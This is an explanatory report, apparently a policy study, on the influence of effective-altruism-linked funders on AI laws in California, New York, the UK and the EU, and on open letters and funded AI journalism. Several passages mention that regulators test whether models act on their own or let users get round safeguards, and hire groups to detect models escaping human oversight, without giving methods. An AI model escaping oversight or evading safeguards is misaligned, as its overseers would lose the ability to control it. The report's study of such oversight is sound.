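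New York's RAISE Act was softened in a similar way. Two Democratic legislators, Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, wrote the bill, and the version that passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of disaster. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the removal of that ban before signing the bill in December. The final text is close to California's, though it gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect in January 2027, unless the campaign for federal pre-emption of state AI laws succeeds first.

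The published safety plans and whistleblower protections in these laws are useful to digital rights groups and anyone else who wants to hold an AI company to account. But whether the laws apply depends on the size of the model and the company behind it, while the fundamental rights impact assessments that AlgorithmWatch is developing start from a particular use of AI and the people it affects. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act covers a welfare office that wrongly cuts off claimants with a small, cheap algorithm. Bills on that kind of harm fared worse in California. Two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom vetoed SB 7, a bill backed by the state's unions that would have stopped employers from relying on software alone to discipline or dismiss workers.

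## The UK summit and the EU AI Act, 2023–2026

The British government made catastrophic AI risk a priority without passing a law, and took about half the nineteen months that California needed, over two bills, to pass one on frontier AI. In March 2023 it published a white paper that promised a "pro-innovation" approach to AI and no new regulator. By November the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had announced a public institute to test the most advanced models and was hosting a world summit on their dangers.

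### Sunak's meeting with the AI companies

In May 2023 Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in Downing Street. After some talk about the economy, he surprised them by turning to the risks of AI, according to Time's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). He invited them to the summit and got each to promise early access to new models so that officials could test the models for dangers.

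Time's two sources also recall Sunak asking why the three had signed a statement comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety published that statement on 30 May, six days after the meeting, so either Sunak knew of it early or the sources confused two conversations. Their account is therefore weak evidence that an EA-funded group put extinction risk on his agenda. According to a UK Government news story, the risks discussed at the meeting did include "existential threats".

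That September, Politico Europe reported on the EA ties of people around Sunak's new Frontier AI Taskforce. Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who also chaired a government research agency, knew the heads of the leading AI companies personally and helped design the taskforce, according to Time. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, was a technology investor who had invested in Anthropic and had warned in the *Financial Times* that April of a race to "God-like AI". Paul Christiano, one of the advisers behind Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, sat on the taskforce's advisory board. Jade Leung, later the institute's chief technology officer, had helped found the Centre for the Governance of AI, an Oxford research group that also got most of its funding from Open Philanthropy.

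Most of these ties were personal or intellectual. Taxpayers provided the taskforce's £100 million, so no donor was paying officials' salaries, whereas Open Philanthropy had done so in Congress.

The taskforce's change of purpose is the best evidence that the advisers mattered. When the government announced it in April 2023, ministers spoke mainly of building British capability in large AI models and using them in public services. Under Hogarth, it concentrated on dangerous capabilities. But Sunak knew Hogarth's views when he appointed him in June, after the *Financial Times* essay and after Sunak had put his own questions to the three executives.

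Sunak also had his own reasons. His government wanted to show it could still lead internationally after leaving the European Union, as an Associated Press report in The Star, *Cutting-edge AI raises fears about risks to humanity* (2023), points out. The EU and the US were already shaping regulation, and PoliticsHome's *Key Players Remain Unconvinced About The Government’s AI Safety Summit* describes frontier risk as a gap Britain could fill. It adds that the subject fascinated Sunak and that people spoke of the summit as his possible legacy.

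Sunak's concern about extinction did not commit him to regulating anyone. In a speech on 26 October, quoted in Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’*, he said people need not lose sleep over existential risk yet, though the consequences would be very serious. He then asked how the government could write sensible laws for something it did not fully understand. Testing in Britain depended on the companies' agreement, which they could withdraw, whereas the EA-linked sponsors of California's bills wanted binding duties on developers.

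EA-linked people supplied much of the content and some of the staff for an initiative that Sunak already had political reasons to want. Without them, he might well have held an AI summit, but probably on a different subject.

### Unions and rights groups write to the prime minister

On 30 October, two days before the summit opened at Bletchley Park, more than 100 organisations and individuals told Sunak in an open letter that he was missing an opportunity. The Trades Union Congress (TUC), the Open Rights Group and Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI, organised the letter (Cantwell-Corn, 2023, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*). Amnesty International, Liberty, Privacy International and Mozilla signed. So did the International Trade Union Confederation, whose affiliates have 191 million members, and the main American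 and European union federations.

The signatories called the summit a "closed door event" preoccupied with remote existential risks. They pointed to harms "in the here and now", such as an algorithm firing someone, a lender profiling applicants by postcode, and the police relying on discredited prediction software. They asked for a wide range of expertise, and for the communities most exposed to such harms to have "a powerful say and equal seat at the table". They argued that dealing with these problems would also lay the foundations for managing future risks.

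These critics objected to the companies that built frontier systems and now wanted to shape the rules, not to effective altruism. Andrew Pakes of the Prospect union came closer to the later criticism in *Andrew Pakes of Prospect union on the government's 'narrow and restricted' AI strategy*. He told Davenport that apocalyptic visions were a convenient way of overlooking everyday AI, and that they made technology seem like something "only clever people can understand".

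The government defended itself only in general terms, insisting that it would have the right mix of people from government, academia, civil society and business. Clifford had already explained that the venue had room for only 100 people, according to Verdict's *Workers most affected by AI will be marginalised by UK summit*. The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a summary of its consultation, cited 24 preparatory events held with partners such as the Royal Society and the Alan Turing Institute. It recorded worries about bias and jobs, said that the summit was mainly about frontier risks, and promised that the new institute would also study "social harms like bias and disinformation".

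The UK Government's list of confirmed attendees includes 46 academic and civil society bodies and 40 from industry. Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety and the Centre for the Governance of AI attended. So did the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects society, the Algorithmic Justice League, and two signatories of the letter, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute. The government excluded organised workers, as no trade union was on the list. The letter's description of civil society's involvement as "selective and limited" was therefore fair, but Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group went too far when she said that the government had excluded critical experts and activists.

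Funders on the rights-based side also had some access to the UK summit. Mozilla attended, as did the Omidyar Group, whose foundation Luminate was a founding member of the European AI Fund.

Criticism also seems to have widened the summit's agenda. Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told PoliticsHome that the first proposal was "very much about existential risk and biosecurity", and that the government added subjects such as misinformation after hearing objections over the summer. Jack Stilgoe, another critic, conceded to PoliticsHome that there had been "some listening".

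Twelve of the civil society participants issued their own statement, which the AI Now Institute published as *As leaders look to international dialogues, civil society summit attendees urge prioritizing regulation*. They asked governments to enforce existing laws, require independent testing, and stop companies from assessing themselves. One signatory was the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank on extreme risks that shares many of the EA movement's concerns. It could sign because binding rules on AI companies, which Sunak was not offering, would serve its aims as well as those of the digital rights groups.

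### The institute loses half its remit

Perrigo (2023) reported in *Inside the U.K.'s AI Safety Summit* that the summit produced an agreement to give governments early access to the companies' systems, but that the agreement had few details. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. By January 2025 it had tested 16 models, at least three of them before release. Its £100 million in funding was about ten times the budget of its American counterpart.

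Its researchers check whether a model could help someone carry out a biological, chemical or cyber attack, whether it can act on its own, and how easily users can get round its safeguards. To avoid sending secrets to a company's servers, they ask about a harmless virus, since a model that can plan advanced experiments on it could do the same for a dangerous one. These tests can find dangers but cannot show that a model is safe.

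The government had little power in the first negotiations over access. Officials asked for the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which would have allowed much deeper inspection. When the companies refused, the officials dropped the request and admitted in private that they should never have made it, because they needed the companies' goodwill to test anything. If any outside group constrained the institute, it was the companies, and their leverage had little to do with EA donors.

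In February 2025 the Labour government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Hogarth, still its chair, said the institute had focused on security from the start. But Fortune (2025) noted that it had looked at AI reinforcing societal biases and had invited grant applications on the subject. The government had promised this work when it defended the summit in 2023.

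Although the new remit suits people who care most about catastrophic risk, its timing suggests that the government dropped the word "bias" to please Washington. The change came days after JD Vance, the American vice-president, attacked AI regulation at a summit in Paris, where Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the final declaration.

Britain's AI policy always extended beyond the frontier agenda. Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) describes Britain's part in drafting the first treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

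### The AI Act's rules on general-purpose models

The European Union was drafting a law, so people there could argue over its wording. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 sorted AI systems by their use. It banned a few practices and set requirements for high-risk uses, such as deciding who gets a job or a welfare payment. It had no separate rules for general-purpose models, which can serve many uses their makers never planned.

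The Act that came into force in August 2024 has two tiers of such rules. Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data, with lighter duties for some open-source models. Developers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties:

- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave (adversarial testing)
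- assess and reduce the systemic risks it may cause
- report serious incidents to the authorities
- protect the model against theft and attack.

The Act presumes that a model is in this tier if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the Commission can add other models. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models and to harm that can spread widely through the products built on them, whether to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The preamble mentions models that copy themselves and escape human control, but also discrimination and threats to privacy, so a regulator could follow the text and concentrate on either kind of danger.

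The Future of Life Institute argued from 2021 that the Act should cover general-purpose systems. The institute is linked to effective altruism more by ideas than by money, since its largest gift came from the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin. The Future Society, a think tank active in Brussels, also pressed for rules on the most capable models. The Council, which represents the member states, first mentioned general-purpose systems in a November 2021 draft but largely exempted them, and the institute objected.

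This early start is a good argument that the influence was real, because few people outside the industry were discussing the question before ChatGPT. The Future of Life Institute also reached lawmakers directly. A few weeks after its pause letter of March 2023, a dozen members of the European Parliament working on the Act responded with a letter promising rules for very powerful AI and calling for a world summit.

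There is also good evidence that officials were already moving toward regulating general-purpose systems. By early December 2022, days after ChatGPT appeared and months before the pause letter, the Council had reversed its position and wanted some of the high-risk duties to apply to these systems. The demand also came from people with concerns other than extinction. In April 2023 the AI Now Institute published a brief against exempting general-purpose systems, supported by some of the best-known critics of longtermism. They argued that an exemption would let large companies push responsibility for biased or unsafe products onto their customers.

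The rules nearly failed late in the negotiations, when France, Germany and Italy proposed in November 2023 that developers regulate themselves through codes of conduct. Mistral, a French AI company, and Aleph Alpha, a German one, lobbied against binding duties. Parliament insisted on binding duties, and the negotiators reached a deal on 9 December. Campaigners on both sides of the argument about existential risk had supported Parliament, so it is almost impossible to say which side's support affected the outcome.

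In *EU policymakers reach an agreement on the AI Act*, an online discussion of the deal, one member of the movement wrote that the effect of any public campaign was hard to judge. The same person complained that Open Philanthropy was too wary of lobbying and spent too much on research, so it seems unlikely that the donor was directing a campaign in Brussels.

Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, alluded to the risk of human extinction from AI in her State of the Union address in September 2023. CEPS (2024), a Brussels think tank, was relieved that the Act left it out. The law requires companies to manage large-scale risks without specifying how large the worst of them might be.

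### Biometric surveillance and impact assessments

Digital rights groups had more at stake in the rules on how AI could be used. They wanted a complete ban on remote biometric identification, such as cameras that recognise faces in a crowd. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to ban its live use in public places. The final Act lets the police use it live to look for victims, prevent terrorist attacks and find suspects in serious crimes, normally with prior authorisation. They can search recorded footage under looser conditions.

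The groups also wanted anyone using a high-risk system to assess its effect on fundamental rights before using it. The Act requires this only of public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance, so an ordinary employer that uses AI to filter job applications is exempt. The assessment must cover who is likely to be affected, what could go wrong, who will oversee the system and what the organisation will do if it causes harm.

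The groups lost more on migration and national security. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for national security, and border authorities can keep their high-risk systems off the public register.

National governments, especially their interior ministries, wanted these exceptions. Nobody has shown that an EA-linked group asked for one, or that Parliament made concessions on biometrics in exchange for the rules on general-purpose models. But the two camps competed for lawmakers' time, and European funders later complained that EU policymakers had mistaken the Future of Life Institute for the voice of civil society.

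Their demands also overlapped. The European AI and Society Fund's *Strategic actions for philanthropy and civil society*, written by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, asks for tightly drawn biometric bans and narrow exemptions for security and migration. It also calls for products like ChatGPT "to address the systemic risks they pose to society". The fund warned that industry would try to widen the loopholes over the following two years unless civil society helped work out the details.

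### Four risks in the code of practice

The most important of those details went into a code of practice, which sets out how developers can meet their duties on general-purpose models. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a company an easier way to show that it complies. Independent experts wrote the code, and nearly a thousand participants commented on drafts.

These experts included people from both camps. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament who had signed the civil society statement at Bletchley, chaired the group on companies' internal risk management. One of her vice-chairs was Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who had signed the statement on extinction, chaired the group on technical safeguards.

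People in AI safety saw the opportunity. *Musings from a Lawyer turned AI Safety researcher (ShortForm)* urged readers to answer a related consultation that would shape the definition of systemic risk, and noted that people outside the EU could take part. Digital rights groups could respond just as easily, but they were probably also busy with policing, migration and welfare.

The drafts shifted their focus towards catastrophic risks. The first, in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that companies had to assess. The third, in March 2025, listed it only as a risk they could consider. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that this misread the law.

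The final code, published in July 2025, lists four risks that every signatory must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they have more discretion in deciding whether they have found any. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the whole code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign.

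The case that EA-linked groups changed the outcome is stronger for the code than for the Act. The code does not give rights and safety equal standing, as the Act did, and its four risks closely resemble those that EA donors had funded research on for years. But the companies were already testing for most of these risks under their own safety policies, and they had been fighting to keep the list short. Discrimination is also harder to test for in a model alone, because it usually depends on who uses the model and on whom. The drafters could have reached the same list for any of these reasons.

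### Who decides what Brussels enforces

The Act's duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and it gave the Commission power to fine developers from August 2026. Bertuzzi (2026) reported for the news service MLex in March 2026 that many officials in the safety unit of the Commission's AI Office had EA links. His article, *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?*, described effective altruism and a tradition of AI ethics based on human rights as competing to decide which risks come first. He found that the catastrophe-focused agenda held "increasing sway".

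The next day, the Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* (2026) reported that the Commission had hired three outside organisations, METR, EquiStamp and Epoch AI, to help its regulators recognise signs that a model might escape human oversight. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, and Epoch AI has received much of its money from Open Philanthropy. METR's head, Beth Barnes, had told a podcast run by 80,000 Hours, the EA careers organisation, that an AI catastrophe might be the biggest risk of death for a young, healthy person in the next few years. Experts disagree sharply about this. The *International AI Safety Report*, which the EU backs, records that some find human extinction plausible and others do not.

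These reports show that people with EA ties hold the relevant posts and contracts, but not that a company has escaped a penalty for discrimination because an official was focused on loss-of-control risks. The safety unit also inherited its priorities, since the code had named its four risks before the Commission signed the contracts. Few organisations can measure whether a model might evade control, and most of those were built with EA money. A Commission with no interest in effective altruism would have had much the same shortlist of contractors to help enforce the same code.

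Still, officials have discretion over which models to examine first, what evidence to demand and when an answer is good enough. The code's open-ended duty to look for other risks will have little effect unless somebody in the AI Office asks about them. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) accepts that long-term risks deserve attention but objects to the "outsized resources" behind longtermism and effective altruism. Those resources have produced candidates with the right technical experience for jobs in the AI Office. Rights-based funders have mostly paid for advocates, who are less likely to apply for such jobs.

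In November 2025, another part of the Commission dealt digital rights groups a larger setback than anything in Bertuzzi's report. Its Digital Omnibus, a package to "simplify" EU technology law, proposed delaying the rules on high-risk uses such as recruitment and welfare by up to 16 months, but kept the original dates for the duties on the most powerful models. The European AI and Society Fund's *Standing up for safeguards* blames the proposal on a wider push for deregulation, which also threatened protections for workers and the climate, and asks foundations to fund a response.

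## Open letters, funded journalism and public commentary

EA-linked organisations also took their case to the public. An open letter is the cheapest way to do that, since it becomes news if enough famous people sign it. Funding journalism costs more and gives the donor less control, because editors decide what to publish. The movement has full control over its own podcasts, newsletters and videos, but they usually reach a smaller audience.

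### The call for a six-month pause

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute released it in the last week of March, two weeks after OpenAI launched GPT-4. The letter asked for a public and verifiable pause, which governments should impose if the companies did not agree quickly. Researchers would use the time to write shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit. The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power, watermarks on synthetic media and liability for harm caused by AI. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the institute did not want to stop all AI research or take existing products off the market.

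Fortune (2023) reported that the open letter calling for a pause on AI development had more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March, among them Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The total later reached 31,810. Some early signatures were false, including those of Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. The Future of Life Institute, which published the letter, then began checking new signatures. Musk's support was also awkward for the institute, because his foundation had given it about $4.2 million in 2021, he had left OpenAI on bad terms, and a few months after signing he launched a competitor, xAI.

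No leading AI lab paused development after the open letter. Politicians were more responsive, and some members of the European Parliament answered with their own letter within weeks.

The first work cited in the letter's footnotes was "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models. Its title refers to programs that string likely words together without understanding them. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) rejected the letter within days in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They called longtermism a "dangerous ideology" that ignores the actual harms of AI systems, including the exploitation of workers, "massive data theft", the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They also argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" makes people trust chatbots too much and hides the responsibility of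 the companies that build them.

Gebru and her co-authors wanted companies to disclose their training data and model designs, and to answer for what their products do. They wanted migrants, gig workers, artists and the people who filter disturbing content to have a say. They were also dismayed by the letter's favourable press. Margaret Mitchell, one of the co-authors, told Reuters (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*) that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have".

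The authors went too far in writing that the letter addressed none of these harms. Its signatories had asked whether machines should be allowed to flood information channels with propaganda, and they had called for watermarks, which the authors had proposed in 2021. But the letter did not mention exploited workers or the use of other people's data. The authors' dismissal of "human-competitive intelligence" as hype now looks mistaken, but their argument about accountability does not depend on it, because a company chooses whether to build and sell a model, however capable it is. Researchers have since tested in experiments whether stories about extinction distract readers from present harms.

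### From one sentence to a proposed ban

The Center for AI Safety avoided several of these problems with its one-sentence statement of 30 May 2023. The statement said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), staff confirmed every signatory by email or personal contact. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed, as did Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but no leader of Meta did. Roose's *New York Times* article *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (2023) reported more than 350 signatories.

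The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* describes its aim as creating "common knowledge" that many experts took the worst risks seriously. A researcher may keep her worries private if she thinks her colleagues would find them absurd, and a public list of respected names shows her that they would not. In the EA Forum discussion *Statement on AI Extinction*, one participant who had also signed the pause letter thought a short, simple text made it easier to build a broad coalition.

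The sentence attracted such a broad group of signatories partly because it required nothing of anyone. Three chief executives could sign it and continue building the systems it warned about. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, also mentioned misinformation and malicious use in the press release, but newspapers quoted the sentence about extinction.

The Future of Life Institute's next big letter, on 22 October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence, which the institute defines as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that the work could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for it. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 initial signatories, including Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon. Susan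 Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, also signed. The institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* lists coverage by the Associated Press, Fox, CNBC, CBS, the *Guardian* and the *Washington Post*. The institute's website has since shown 134,015 signatures. Its lists of notable supporters include researchers at the leading AI companies but not Altman, Hassabis or Amodei.

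The institute had also changed how it presented the danger. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists lost jobs, freedoms and civil liberties first among its concerns, and extinction last. The institute published a poll with the letter, in which 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the current unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, cited the poll as evidence that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll does not show that, since a person can want some regulation without opposing the race, and others may have had no opinion.

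Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) noted that Silicon Valley had not heeded the institute's earlier letter. Such letters have been much better at getting attention than at changing what companies do.

### Future Perfect and the money from FTX

The American news site Vox opened a section called Future Perfect in October 2018 to cover important problems from an effective altruist point of view. Dylan Matthews, one of its founders, said in Nieman Lab's *Will Vox’s new section on effective altruism…well, do any good?* (2018) that subjects such as animal welfare got too little coverage elsewhere. The first day's stories were about extreme poverty, epidemics and Bill Gates. In the talk *Future Perfect*, Piper, one of the section's first writers, recalls hearing rumours of the project at an EA conference in San Francisco, where Matthews was telling people about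 the grant behind it.

That grant was $380,000 over 14 months and came from the Rockefeller Foundation, which is not an EA donor. Later donors included Animal Charity Evaluators and the BEMC Foundation, according to the EA Forum's *Future Perfect*. The section was therefore tied to the movement mainly by ideas, and Vox did not hide this. In its *Ethics and Guidelines* (2026), Vox promises that donors do not affect its editorial independence and that it will disclose a current grant when it writes about the company that gave it. These rules protect individual stories, but donors can still choose which subjects get a section.

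In August 2022 Future Perfect received $200,000 from Building a Stronger Future, Sam Bankman-Fried's family foundation, according to InfluenceWatch, a conservative site that tracks donors. The foundation had also promised ProPublica (2022), an investigative non-profit, $5 million over three years for reporting on pandemics and biosecurity. The Intercept was due to receive $4 million, according to a Fox News report carried by the Mammoth Times, and Semafor took an investment of undisclosed size from Bankman-Fried.

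ProPublica had planned to hire a whole reporting team, but it had received only $1.6 million of its grant when FTX collapsed and had no prospect of getting the rest. It promised in December 2022 to return the money and reached an agreement with FTX's administrators eleven months later. The Fine Print (2022) reported that Vox had also decided to return its $200,000, while The Intercept was still deciding what to do with the $500,000 it had received. Nobody has shown that the money bought kinder coverage of Bankman-Fried, but newsrooms had learned how quickly they could lose a single large donor.

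### Reporters paid by the Tarbell Center

Cillian Crosson founded the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, the largest EA-funded effort in journalism, in 2022 after taking part in an incubator for new charities. Manifund's database of AI safety grants records about $26 million in donations to the center since then. Coefficient Giving gave $23.1 million (89%), Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn $2.1 million, and the Future of Life Institute $150,000.

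Tarbell's main programme resembles the Horizon fellowships in Congress. The Tarbell Center's *Fellowship* describes three months of training in AI and journalism, followed by nine months as a reporter at a news organisation. Past hosts include Bloomberg, the *Guardian*, *Time*, NBC News and CBS News. Applicants take a work test, then interview with Tarbell and with newsrooms. Fellows starting in 2027 will earn between $75,000 and $120,000, and senior fellows up to $135,000. Tarbell also makes small grants to freelancers and supports experienced writers on longer projects.

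Crosson says that Tarbell never directs "coverage, assignments, or angles". In *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, Tani (2025) reports that people at Bloomberg, NBC and The Verge's parent company said fellows work under the outlets' own editors. There is no evidence to the contrary.

Tarbell does, however, have a view about what journalists should take seriously. In a fundraising appeal, the Tarbell Center (2025) named reporters' scepticism about transformative AI as one reason newsrooms would fail to cover it urgently enough. It wanted every major newsroom to have a team that understood "societal-scale risks". In *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open*, a post on the EA Forum, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism (2025) told potential applicants that journalists can "drive engagement with specific policy proposals". If this view affects coverage, it probably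 does so through the choice and training of fellows rather than through interference with stories.

The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reviewed articles by the 2025 fellows and found AI safety and regulation among the most frequent topics. The newspaper gave no counts and did not compare the fellows with other reporters on the same beat, so the review cannot show whether the funding affected their coverage. Its examples include chatbots that encourage self-harm, deepfakes, bigotry in AI models and the energy use of data centres. These are mostly present harms that digital rights groups also raise, so they fit poorly with the idea of a campaign about extinction risk.

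The programme grew from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025, and Tarbell has since begun to fund news organisations directly. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) reported in October 2026 that Tarbell would give newsrooms and other reporting projects $10 million by the end of 2027. A year earlier, it had planned a $500,000 pilot. The money can pay for whole reporting teams, new media ventures and series, according to *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (Roush, 2026).

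The first grant, of $480,000, went to *Machine Gods*, a video podcast at the American public broadcaster NPR. Its hosts, Casey Newton and Kevin Roose, had covered the extinction statement for the *New York Times*. Abu-Fadel (2026) reported in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* that NPR will receive a separate $250,000. Losing a grant could disrupt a newsroom more than losing a fellow, because a programme built on the grant may have to close.

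In September 2026 Tarbell returned $28,650 it had raised through Manifund, a funding platform popular with effective altruists, because Manifund had hired Caroline Ellison, Bankman-Fried's former colleague.

### OpenAI's complaint to NBC

In autumn 2025 a Tarbell fellow at NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against non-profits that criticised it. According to Tani, OpenAI complained privately to NBC about who had paid the reporter. One of the non-profits in the story was the Future of Life Institute, which also funds Tarbell. NBC added a disclosure to the article.

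OpenAI was right about the disclosure, which readers should have had from the start. No reporting shows that the company gave NBC grounds to correct the story, and it declined to comment to Tani. Crosson accused OpenAI of trying to discredit independent reporting instead of addressing its findings.

The disclosure also covered the smaller of two possible conflicts of interest. The Future of Life Institute has supplied less than 1% of Tarbell's money, while Coefficient Giving has supplied most of it. Coefficient Giving's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, which a reader of a critical story about OpenAI might well want to know. However, Tani found that the fellows had written critically about both companies.

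Tani thought editors should hesitate before accepting reporters paid by an organisation with an ideological view of the subject, especially when public trust in the media is so low. His own outlet had briefly taken on a Tarbell fellow and ended the arrangement without publishing any of the fellow's work. He asked an expert on non-profit media ethics for an opinion, but the expert had ties to one of the organisations involved and declined.

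### Other donors in the newsroom

Outside funding for reporters is common. The news agency AP reports that philanthropies increasingly fund for-profit news companies as well as non-profit ones, and it accepts such grants itself while keeping editorial control. Roush (2026) reports in *The Economist to host Fund for American Studies fellow* that the Fund for American Studies, an educational group that promotes free markets, announced a fellowship at *The Economist*. Vox has another donor-funded section, on economic growth. Radio Free's *How Vox’s new Silicon Valley-funded ‘Abundance’ vertical* (2025) accuses the section's funder, the foundation of the former energy trader John Arnold, of serving Silicon Valley's political interests.

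Rights-based funders pay for AI journalism too. The Pulitzer Center, a non-profit that supports reporting around the world, runs a fellowship funded by the MacArthur and Ford foundations, Luminate and the Omidyar Network, among others. According to the Pulitzer Center's *AI Accountability Network*, 35 fellows reported in 29 countries over the first four rounds. Their subjects include welfare algorithms, the environmental effects of data centres and gig workers who unknowingly train systems used for repression. Several of the same foundations have supported The Markup, a newsroom that investigates technology.

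The Pulitzer Center is at least as open about its opinions as Tarbell. Its *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* (2026) criticises technology companies for "pushing inevitability and extinction narratives". Each of the nine new fellows must plan how communities and policymakers will use their findings, and the center says earlier fellows' work led to new legislation in Brazil. Anyone who considers Tarbell's funding improper because its donors care about policy would have to object to this fellowship as well.

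The two programmes spend very different amounts. A Pulitzer fellow gets up to $25,000 over ten months, so all nine fellows together receive at most $225,000 in direct support, less than half of Tarbell's grant for one podcast. Many Pulitzer fellows are freelancers or work for small outlets in countries such as Malawi, Indonesia and Colombia, where $25,000 goes further. Tarbell places its fellows mainly with well-known organisations in the United States and Britain, close to the people who regulate the largest AI companies.

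Tarbell also depends much more on one donor than seems usual from these precedents, and it pays the reporters itself. Report for America places journalists in local newsrooms, but the newsrooms employ them. Its *FAQs for Newsrooms* presents this arrangement as a safeguard, in addition to the usual rule that donors have no say over coverage.

OpenAI is itself a substantial funder of newsrooms. In 2025 it paid for four local newsrooms at Axios (Nieman Lab, *OpenAI will fund four Axios Local newsrooms*, 2025). In 2026 it committed another $5 million, plus $3 million in credits, to the American Journalism Project (Axios, *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news*, 2026). Two months later it added $5 million, plus $5 million in credits, for AI fellowships run by the Lenfest Institute. *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that it was the only funder of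 that round. The cash in those two 2026 commitments equals Tarbell's entire pledge. OpenAI is therefore in a poor position to object to interested parties paying for journalism, although the conflicts of interest differ, since its money supports local news and the use of AI in newsrooms while Tarbell pays for reporting about AI.

### The movement's own outlets and its critics in the press

EA-linked organisations also reach the public without going through newsrooms. 80,000 Hours has a long-running interview podcast. The Center for AI Safety publishes a newsletter and *AI Frontiers*, a site for expert commentary. The Future of Life Institute has a podcast and a newsletter with more than 60,000 subscribers, and in 2025 it offered over $100,000 in prizes for digital media that promoted its ideas.

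Tarbell runs a publication, *Transformer*, which had about 6,000 subscribers in 2025 and is written for "key decision-makers". According to Tarbell, the *New York Times*, Politico and the *Financial Times* have cited it. A small outlet can influence public debate if decision-makers and journalists at larger outlets read it.

None of this gave the movement much control over its image. Tani reported that after a run of critical stories in Politico, Open Philanthropy hired experienced political communications staff and changed its name to Coefficient Giving. By autumn 2026, the *New York Post* was calling effective altruism a "wacky cult" and the Daily Caller had named it "The AI Doomsday Cartel".

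In *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), an AFP article from that November carried by eNCA, Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, said the movement's ideas were "just strange enough" for people to misinterpret them sincerely. He said the movement could explain them better, and saw the scrutiny as an opportunity because people had become curious. Sjir Hoeijmakers of Giving What We Can thought it was good that the movement had no leader or spokesperson, but admitted that as a result "sometimes the story doesn't get told".

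Robinson also said it would be false to equate effective altruism with AI safety, since global health had received much more money than AI for many years. This is a fair correction to much of the press coverage, but past funding doesn't show what new members want to do. 34th Street Magazine's *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time*, a feature by students at the University of Pennsylvania, found that the movement's younger recruits were almost all drawn to AI. Brian Berkey, a philosopher at the university who has long supported the movement's work on poverty, told the magazine he feared it would come to attract only a narrow group of people. Hazem Hassan, the president of the student club, prepared for his interview by searching the EA Forum for advice on talking to journalists.

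## The objections of digital rights groups and the replies

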